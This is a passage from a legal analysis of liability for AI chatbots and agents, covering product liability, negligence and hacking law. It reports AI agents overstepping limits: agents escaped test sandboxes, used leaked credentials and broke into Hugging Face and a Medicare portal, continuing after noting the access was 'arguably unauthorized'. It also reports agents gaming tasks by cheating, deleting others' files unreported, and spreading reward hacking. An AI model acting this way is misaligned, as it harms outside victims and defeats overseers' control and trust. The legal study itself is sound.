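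Judge Conway's distinction works for an age check, which is separate from anything the chatbot writes. It is much harder to apply to a model trained to be affectionate or to prolong conversations, because those traits exist only in the words it produces. She did not decide that the words were a product. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that they were speech protected by the First Amendment, so the defendants could have raised that defense again. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury considered whether the app caused Sewell's death and no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

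In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a San Francisco state court in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Adam, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It has argued that he misused ChatGPT and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

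Whether anyone at OpenAI read those alerts matters to only some of the claims. It does not affect the argument that a safely designed chatbot would have ended the conversations by itself. For negligence, the parents can argue that OpenAI should have made the alerts trigger a response, whether or not its staff saw them. For punitive damages, they would need to show that someone senior at OpenAI knew users in danger were getting no adequate response and consciously disregarded the danger. The parents amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had intentionally weakened its safeguards. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided in *Raine* whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI is liable.

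Bernard and Hendrix described five new private complaints against OpenAI in mid-October, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. That case is closer to the mushroom book case because the alleged danger lay in the advice. Unlike the book, whose text was the same for every reader, ChatGPT allegedly wrote its schedule for one patient.

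### The EU's new directive

Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, also titled *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

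Member states must write the new rules into national law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that in Germany they will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament. If Austria misses the deadline, an injured Austrian generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

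The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's preamble, a company whose product can develop unexpected behaviour is still liable if that behaviour causes damage. This comes close to ruling out the defence that nobody foresaw what a developer's agent would do. Under the preamble, a company also cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect in a warning.

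"Manufacturer" includes a company that puts its own brand on someone else's product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling a rebranded agent is therefore liable as if it had built the agent, and that no clause in its contract can take away the victim's right to hold it liable. The term also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. An operator that assembles an agent around a bought-in model might therefore count as a manufacturer, depending on how much of the work it did.

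A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The directive removes this defence for software and updates within the manufacturer's control, and for missing updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so a developer could be liable for a defect it introduced into a model two years after release.

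Once a claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The order can cover documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. One example in the preamble is a product that lacks legally required logging.

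Even after disclosure, a claimant may find it excessively difficult to prove how a trained model failed. The claimant then only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the system works. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the scientific-knowledge defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Member states may restrict the defence for particular kinds of product, and some may keep older national rules that exclude it.

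An English case under the 1985 directive, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), suggests how a court might treat an agent with a known error rate. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors already knew that some donated blood was infectious but, for much of the period, had no way to test individual bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could find the defect in a particular bag. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its agents sometimes delete the wrong files could not rely on the defence just because it was unable to predict which ones. Its general knowledge of the risk would defeat the defence, although such knowledge did not help Walters prove fault.

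The directive covers a much narrower range of harm. People, but not companies, can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and destruction of data that they do not use for work. Invasion of privacy, discrimination and pure economic loss (losing money without any injury or damage) do not count by themselves, and the directive does not list damage to reputation as a harm it covers.

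A customer whose agent wiped her family photographs could therefore claim, unless she could restore them from a backup at no cost. PocketOS could not claim for its production database, and the builder could not claim for lost customers. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, ActuIA reports. The directive would not help them recover that money.

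The preamble also states that information is not a product. In 2021 the CJEU reached a similar result under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. Courts could treat a chatbot's medical advice in the same way. But software that composes dangerous advice for a particular patient is probably better seen as having malfunctioned, since the directive is meant to cover damage that software causes "through its execution". No court has ruled on either reading under the new rules.

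Outside the EU, Australian consumer law already includes computer software in its definition of goods. The United Kingdom still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers goods and electricity but does not mention software.

### Negligence by the operator

If the operator is not a manufacturer, the victim will often have to prove negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were still arguing this October about whether to revive it. National law therefore still governs these claims.

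A claimant must show that the operator owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Duty is easiest to establish for physical damage. If an agent that controls an office's heating lets the pipes freeze and floods the flat below, few judges would hesitate. Pure economic loss is much harder to recover. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost customers after a huge gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes. California's Supreme Court held that the gas company owed those businesses no duty to guard against purely economic losses. A restaurant would face the same difficulty if somebody else's agent cancelled its bookings by mistake. (Careless statements have their own rules, which is why Moffatt could recover money from Air Canada.)

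Courts are also cautious about imposing a duty to prevent other people's crimes. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is weaker for an operator whose own agent did the damage, because no independent criminal committed the harmful act.

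The operator need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while an eight-year-old boy was exploring, and the paraffin vapour caused an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords still found for him, because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp. But the kind of harm must be foreseeable. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), workers carelessly spilled oil from a ship into Sydney harbour, and it later caught fire. The company operating the ship was not liable for the fire damage, because it could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water.

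An operator like the review firm can foresee that an agent with access to passwords and the internet might enter somebody's system without permission. *Hughes* suggests that this is enough, even if the operator could not foresee that the agent would find a particular supplier's password.

To decide whether the operator took reasonable care, a court can use Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. If a task does not require permission to delete production data, withholding that permission is a small burden, so an operator that grants it anyway will find the decision hard to defend.

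The claimant must then prove that the precaution would probably have prevented the harm. Evidence might come from experiments like the one in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), in which Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent. If an operator had omitted such an instruction, and those rates applied to its agent, the instruction would have prevented about 74 per cent of the cheating, which is above the 50 per cent threshold that civil courts usually apply. But four of the models cheated more after an instruction, so the average might be wrong for the operator's model. Causation is much easier to prove if the operator failed to block a permission than if it failed to give a stricter instruction, because the agent could not have used a permission it did not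 have.

Herbosch argues that uncertainty about causation is not unique to AI. He compares it to medical malpractice cases in which the patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment, and notes that the legal system already has ways of handling them.

### What published misconduct rates make foreseeable

Operators can now look up how often different models misbehave in tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged across 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team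 was using, and finished without reporting it.

These results are good evidence that the *kind* of harm is foreseeable. After reading about the cache, an operator could hardly claim it was unforeseeable that an agent might delete somebody else's files. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* adds further evidence from 3,607 public user reports, of which a language model classified 622 as destructive actions and 237 as unauthorised access. The site warns that the reports are unverified. Nor can anyone calculate a rate from them, because users rarely post about runs in which nothing went wrong.

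The tracker is much weaker evidence of how likely harm was in a particular deployment. An agent can cheat without injuring anyone outside the company that runs it, and ordinary work may lead to cheating more or less often than Gray Swan's scenarios do. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. A defendant's lawyer would certainly point out that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it funds the public tests itself.

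Whether an agent cheats can depend more on its setting than on its model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An operator that runs agents in large teams therefore cannot rely on a low rate of cheating in tests of single agents.

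An invented example shows how much the cheating rate could matter in Hand's formula. Suppose an operator runs 2,000 jobs a month, one cheat in a hundred harms an outsider, and each such incident costs the outsider $20,000. At a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent, the expected harm is $3,200 a month. At 62.8 per cent, it is $251,200. A reviewer who costs $8,000 a month and prevents half of the incidents would reduce the expected harm by only $1,600 a month at the lower rate, so the operator could reasonably do without one. At the higher rate, the reviewer would reduce it by $125,600, and going without one would be negligent.

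A claimant could also argue that the operator should have chosen a model that cheats less. That argument has some force when the gap is as wide as this one, but a single ranking is not enough to prove it. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models, which cheated more than the leaders, were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An operator worried about attackers might sensibly choose one of them. The operator's own tests and logs would be better evidence than any public ranking, because they come from the tasks, permissions and instructions it actually used.

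### Harm without carelessness

In the cheaper version of that example, the operator acts reasonably and outsiders still lose an average of $3,200 a month, which they cannot recover in negligence. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from comparing AI agents with employees. If a clerk carelessly deletes a stranger's files at work, the employer is generally liable even if it hired, trained and supervised the clerk perfectly. If the employer replaces the clerk with an AI agent that makes the same mistake, the stranger has to prove that the employer itself was careless, because the agent is not an employee and cannot be negligent. Automating the job leaves the victim worse off for the same harm,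 while the employer receives the savings.

Product liability fills part of this gap because the victim may be able to sue the developer without proving fault. But a rare mistake does not necessarily make a product defective, and the rules often do not cover the people most likely to suffer from an agent's mistakes on a computer, such as businesses that lose data or money. A US Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would make developers strictly liable for certain defects even if they had taken "all possible care", according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

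Herbosch thinks tort law needs targeted refinements for AI agents, not an overhaul. He objects to treating AI as uniquely disruptive when it largely resembles traditional products. In his view, the real difficulties arise with very complex systems and with systems that largely benefit people other than those who would be liable. A hospital's diagnostic agent is plausibly a system of the second kind, because patients get most of the benefit. If the hospital had to pay for every error, it might stop using an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors. That is a good argument against imposing strict liability on every operator, but it is much weaker when a firm uses an agent to save on wages and leaves strangers to bear the losses from its mistakes.

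## Criminal law and agents that break into computers

A civil court can order a company to pay for harm that nobody intended, but a criminal court usually has to find that someone was at least reckless, because a conviction condemns the defendant and may lead to prison. As a result, there may be no one to convict when an AI agent does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

### Using a program, releasing it and failing to stop it

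In 1840 an Englishwoman named Catharine Michael, who wanted to kill her baby, gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it unused on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael was guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the boy meant any harm and the poison reached the baby in a way she had not planned. Lawyers call a person whom a criminal uses in this way an innocent agent. This meaning of "agent" is unrelated to the one in agency law.

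An operator who tells an AI agent to break into a rival's computer is in much the same position as Michael. A court may not need the doctrine, because it can treat the software as a tool, as the Seventh Circuit did with Coscia's trading programs. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, takes this view of a user who deliberately directs an agent to hack. The operator must still have the guilty intent herself. In the invented case, nobody at the review website wanted to see the supplier's database, and the agent has no intent of its own that a court could attribute to them.

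A person can commit an offence that requires only recklessness, such as some forms of homicide, without wanting a crime to happen. Just Security describes how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a burning Pinto, alleging that executives had known about the danger and ignored it to save money. The jury acquitted the company, although a civil jury in *Grimshaw* had awarded punitive damages over the same model. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors saw "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the distracted backup driver instead. A case against the people who released a dangerous AI agent would be stronger if they had ignored repeated warnings about it, as Knoller did with her dogs. But most fraud and hacking offences require intent or knowledge, so recklessness is not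 enough for them.

A person can also acquire the mental element after an innocent act. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep while smoking and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to the next room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, although he had started the fire by accident, once he knew about it he had a duty to do what he could, even if that was only to call the fire brigade.

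An operator who learns that its agent is inside someone else's computer and leaves it there resembles Miller. American states differ more on when a person has a duty to deal with a danger he has created. But if the operator then starts another run with the same permissions, a prosecutor may not need to rely on that duty, because starting the run is a new act by someone who now knows what is likely to happen.

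A few offences have no mental element. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a drug wholesaler shipped mislabelled and substandard medicine. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the company's president, Joseph Dotterweich, without proof that he knew about the shipments. The Court reasoned that Congress had put the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger" because customers could not protect themselves.

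*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this rule to the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors found evidence of rats in a Baltimore warehouse. John Park had delegated hygiene to others and thought they were dealing with it. The Court upheld his conviction and fines totalling $250, because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem. An executive who was powerless to do so would have a defence.

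If Park had given pest control to an AI agent, and the agent had cancelled the exterminator, his legal position would have been no better, because he could have overruled it. Responsible-officer offences are therefore well suited to wrongs carried out by automated systems. But they exist only where a legislature has created them, mainly to protect the public from unsafe food, medicine and similar dangers. The main hacking statutes in the United States, Britain and Australia all require intent.

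### Criminal inquiries into chatbot output

Florida is considering whether existing criminal law applies to the developer of a chatbot. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reported that Attorney General James Uthmeier had expanded his investigation of OpenAI, which is separate from the state's civil suit, to include possible criminal charges. On 8 September he also proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). That proposal suggests he is not certain the existing offences are enough.

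A prosecutor's most obvious theory would be that ChatGPT helped a user commit a crime. In Florida, an accomplice must intend the crime to happen and do something to assist it. In the Florida State University shooting, for example, the prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI wanted the gunman to succeed, and nobody seriously suggests that anyone did.

Just Security compares two prosecutions that show how hard it is to prove this kind of intent against a business. Staff at Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, removed explicit wording from them and coached customers on getting past moderation. Three of its officers were convicted at trial and two others pleaded guilty. Federal prosecutors charged FedEx with continuing to ship drugs for illegal online pharmacies after officials had repeatedly warned it. FedEx had treated the pharmacies like any other customer,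 and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

OpenAI offers ChatGPT to everybody on similar terms, as FedEx did with its deliveries, but ChatGPT's answer to a user planning a crime can be as closely tailored as anything Backpage's staff wrote. Tailoring was good evidence against Backpage because employees did it, and their edits showed what they wanted. When a model tailors an answer and nobody reviews it, the tailoring is very little evidence of what anyone at the company wanted.

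Florida prosecutors could instead allege manslaughter by culpable negligence, which does not require an intent to kill. They would have to prove a reckless disregard for human life, and that OpenAI's conduct caused the death even though another person chose to pull the trigger. A safety warning that an executive read and rejected would help prove recklessness but not causation.

Paris prosecutors have been investigating the social network X, where Elon Musk's chatbot Grok posts. They widened the inquiry in November 2025 after Grok wrote, in French, that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection. They widened it again in January 2026 over sexual images Grok had generated of real people. Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. The suspected offences included denying crimes against humanity and complicity in distributing sexual images of children.

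Under the French Penal Code, serious offences require intent unless the law provides otherwise, and an accomplice must knowingly help. Prosecutors could use the public complaints about the images to show knowledge, since anyone at X who read them and kept the feature running knew in general what it was producing. Knowledge is harder to show for the Auschwitz post, because Grok composed it and apparently nobody at the company had seen it. French press law often avoids this problem by treating a publication's director as the main offender, on the theory that checking the text was the director's job. For online material, however, that rule covers only messages fixed before they reach the public, so X could argue that it doesn't cover a reply Grok composes and posts immediately.

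### The intrusions of 2026

In these inquiries, a person often made the request that led to the harmful output. In three sets of intrusions disclosed in 2026, AI agents entered the computers of outside organisations without anyone asking them to.

The best-known incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The company ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI (2026) explained that it also switched off safeguards that its public products use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers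 at the firm Ballard Spahr, put the total at about 17,000 actions in under two days.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the intrusion did not improve their scores.

It took nine days from the start of the compromise to identify the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system without naming its operator. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the activity, and they connected it with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that there had been "no malicious intent".

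The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July also happened during hacking tests, but its models did not have to break out of anything because they already had internet access. Anthropic reported that in four runs against one organisation, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application.

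In the first of these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 noted in its written reasoning that the target was real, and continued. OpenAI's agents left similar evidence. One wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized." If a human hacker had written that and continued, prosecutors would have had very strong evidence of intent. But because an AI agent wrote it, the sentence would matter to a criminal court mainly if an employee had read it in time to stop the attack.

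Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs an intrusion into an Australian government portal from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one agency, then got into the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia.

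OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". But the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said nobody at that stage believed the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

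### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

American prosecutors would look first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute. Clause (a)(2) covers anyone who obtains information from a "protected computer" by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond their authorisation. Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected, including many outside the United States, and reading the information counts as obtaining it. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, partly because it did not want to convict people who accessed someone else's files by accident.

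Clause (a)(5) contains three offences of causing damage, which the statute defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. They differ in what the defendant must have intended.

| Clause | What the defendant must do deliberately | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Access the computer without authorisation | None required for obtaining the information |
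| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program, code or command | Intent to cause damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Access the computer without authorisation | Recklessness about causing damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Access the computer without authorisation | None required for causing damage and loss |

A student who guesses a teacher's password and reads the exam marks has broken clause (a)(2). If he also sends the school's server a command meant to wipe the marks, and it does, he has broken (a)(5)(A) too. If he only wants to look around, but uses a program he knows could easily crash the server, and it does, he has broken (a)(5)(B). If the server crashes for a reason he had no cause to expect, and the school has to pay for repairs, (a)(5)(C) still applies.

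His sister borrows his laptop and opens what she thinks is her own school account, but he has left the laptop logged in as the teacher. She has not intentionally accessed anything without authorisation, so if she crashes the server, neither (B) nor (C) applies, however careless she was. The prosecutor must prove a deliberate intrusion before recklessness about damage becomes relevant.

The review website could use the same defence, because nobody at the firm intended the entry. Its agent opened the supplier's database and obtained information, which would probably have broken clause (a)(2) if a person had done it deliberately. The firm's position would change if it had told the agent to get the supplier's prices even if that meant using somebody else's password, or if the owner had read the complaint on the ninth day and sent the agent back in.

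Clause (g) lets a victim sue for damage or loss caused by a violation. The victim has to meet one of several conditions, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Investigation costs count, so two engineers who each charge $100 an hour could reach that figure in 25 hours. The victim must also prove the violation, including its mental element. Proving this is harder, although the standard is only the balance of probabilities. The clause also rules out actions for "the negligent design or manufacture" of software, so a victim of a badly designed agent cannot use it to bring a product liability claim.

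### Morris and the intention to enter

*United States v. Morris* is the closest precedent for a program that enters computers its author never chose. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the internet in November 1988. He wanted to show how weak the network's security was, and he designed the program to be hard to notice.

Morris had the program check whether a computer already held a copy. Because an administrator could fake the answer, he also had it copy itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. He badly underestimated how often the program would check. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding. He and a friend sent out instructions for stopping the program, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

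At the time, the CFAA punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation, prevented their authorised use and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the harm. The Second Circuit held that "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress later divided the damage offence into tiers, and clause (a)(5)(C) still requires intent for the access but not for the damage.

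Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* to support liability for the July intrusions, because Morris's program spread and caused damage without further direction from him. The comparison holds for the agent's choice of targets. An operator that deliberately sends an agent to break into other people's computers cannot defend itself by saying it didn't know which ones the agent would pick or didn't expect damage.

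The comparison with Morris is much weaker for the entry itself. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers. OpenAI says it tried to isolate its agents, and Anthropic says it believed the test machines were offline. If those accounts are accurate, neither company intended the entry, and Morris's conviction required that intent.

A prosecutor could reply that both companies told their models to break into something, and that Anthropic's instructions did not limit where Claude could look. This is reasonable, but the testers had in mind computers they were entitled to attack. A man at a shooting range intends to fire his gun, but if the bullet goes through the wall and kills somebody outside, he has not intentionally shot a person. Transferred intent, which covers a killer who aims at one victim and hits another, does not apply because he had no unlawful intent to transfer.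 Homicide law has lesser offences for a reckless shooter, but the CFAA has no offence of reckless entry.

A court would not have to accept the companies' descriptions of their own intentions and could check them against the instructions, the network settings and messages between staff. On the published facts, the Medicare breach looks even less like *Morris*, because the agent had a research task that did not involve breaking into anything.

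### Safeguards switched off

Cohen and colleagues see a plausible case under clause (a)(5)(B). They argue that a company might consciously disregard a known risk if it assigns a highly capable model to exploit software, disables its safeguards and leaves it with even restricted access to an outside network. OpenAI's chronology provides some support for this argument.

In May, two months before the main intrusion, OpenAI's agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Late that month an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were probing the internal network and leaving each other messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service.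 OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the flaw that responders had identified. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for the July response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. A prosecutor would want to know who saw the internet access in May, whether that person also knew about the borrowed credentials, and who approved the restart. A manager who knew all this and went ahead would look reckless. If three people each knew only a part, the government would have to rely on the disputed theory of collective knowledge. The repairs also count in OpenAI's favour, since a company that tries to close the gap is not obviously disregarding the risk.

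The evidence of recklessness against Anthropic is weaker. It had also removed some safeguards, but it says it did not know before the July review that the connection was open. A person cannot consciously disregard a risk she is unaware of. Failing to check the connection was arguably negligent, but no CFAA offence covers negligent access.

Even strong evidence that OpenAI was reckless would not by itself establish a violation of clause (a)(5)(B), which requires intentional access as well as recklessness about *damage*. The theory substitutes recklessness for the intent to access. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, in which a court let a CFAA claim proceed over a remote software update that had damaged a vehicle's system. That case differs because Porsche sent the update to the cars on purpose, while OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face.

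Alston & Bird suggest another way to hold an operator liable if it gave its agent broad or vague instructions. If the operator knew that the agent had serious hacking abilities, a court might consider whether unauthorised access was foreseeable enough to satisfy the statute, and might treat a deliberate failure to ask how the agent got its results as wilful blindness. Foreseeability is a negligence standard, though, so using it here would stretch the word "intentionally" a long way. Wilful blindness could fairly establish that an operator knew its agent had no permission to enter a computer, but it is harder to see how it could establish that the operator wanted the agent to enter.

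Others think current law may not cover such intrusions. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", Stanciuc reported. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the attack on Hugging Face was a concrete example of AI agents exposing gaps in the law, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Ohm suggested amending the CFAA, and senators have proposed their own bill.

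For criminal hacking charges, Weil's warning is more convincing than the recklessness theory because it fits the words of the statute, and judges normally resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If he meant that victims have no civil remedy either, he overstated his case. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was negligent in restarting its tests, although it might struggle to recover purely economic losses.

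### Official action since the intrusions

On 2 June 2026, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a later crime. Cohen and colleagues warn that companies may now face legal risk that did not exist a few months earlier.

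The order makes an investigation more likely, but it cannot change what a prosecutor has to prove, because only Congress can remove the word "intentionally" from the CFAA. Alston & Bird are right that the order does not expand that statute. The order's wording also fits deliberate hackers best, since a company whose agent escapes from a test has not "employed" it to break into anything. Under the charging policy the Justice Department adopted in 2022, prosecutors were not to bring an unauthorised-access case unless the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

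At the end of July, Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by an AI agent. Civil courts had made more progress. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, customers gave Perplexity's AI-powered browser their Amazon passwords so it could shop for them. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the browser, but alleges that the access continued. A federal trial judge found Amazon likely to succeed on some claims and granted an injunction, which was suspended during an appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

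The mental element was much easier to establish in that case, because people at Perplexity knew what their browser was for and had heard from Amazon that it was not welcome. A company whose agent enters a stranger's computer overnight has received no such warning. This difference matters partly because the Ninth Circuit ruled in August that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". If only a person can access a computer, then only a person's intention can make the access intentional. The operator therefore cannot blame the agent, and a prosecutor has to prove the operator's own intention without substituting the agent's reasoning for it.

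### Hacking offences outside the United States

Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if he causes a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing at the time that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so somebody who sends an agent to break into whatever it can find is guilty even if he never learns the victims' names. An operator who starts an agent on lawful work, however, has a strong defence. A separate British offence covers recklessly impairing a computer, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems also requires member states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access, but allows them to exempt minor cases.

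Australia's offence of accessing restricted data, in section 478.1 of the federal Criminal Code, would be an obvious starting point for the Medicare breach. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant caused the access, intended to cause it and knew that it was unauthorised. OpenAI plausibly caused the access by running the agent. But on the published facts, nobody at OpenAI wanted the agent to enter the portal, and the company's security team had documented the breach only by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened.

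OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia. That delay could matter to a regulator, or to a court deciding whether the company dealt responsibly with a known problem. It could also be evidence of recklessness if the company had kept similar agents running without new precautions. The delay would not help prove the hacking offence, because a person who learns in August what an agent did in June cannot have intended it at the time.

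## Statutes and proposals that change the required state of mind

Legislators have started to change these rules, in different directions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defense, while Texas has made intent a condition of its main AI prohibitions. Several federal proposals would make liability easier to prove. None appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

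An invented case makes these statutes and proposals easier to compare. A dental practice uses an AI agent to fill cancelled appointments. The practice tested the agent for a month, limited it to a calendar, an email account and a web browser, and has someone check its logs every week. One night the agent finds a flaw in a rival clinic's booking system and cancels 40 of the clinic's appointments so that those patients can come to the practice instead. The rival loses $8,000. Nobody told the agent to do this, and neither the practice nor the developer had seen an agent do anything like it.

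### Removing an excuse

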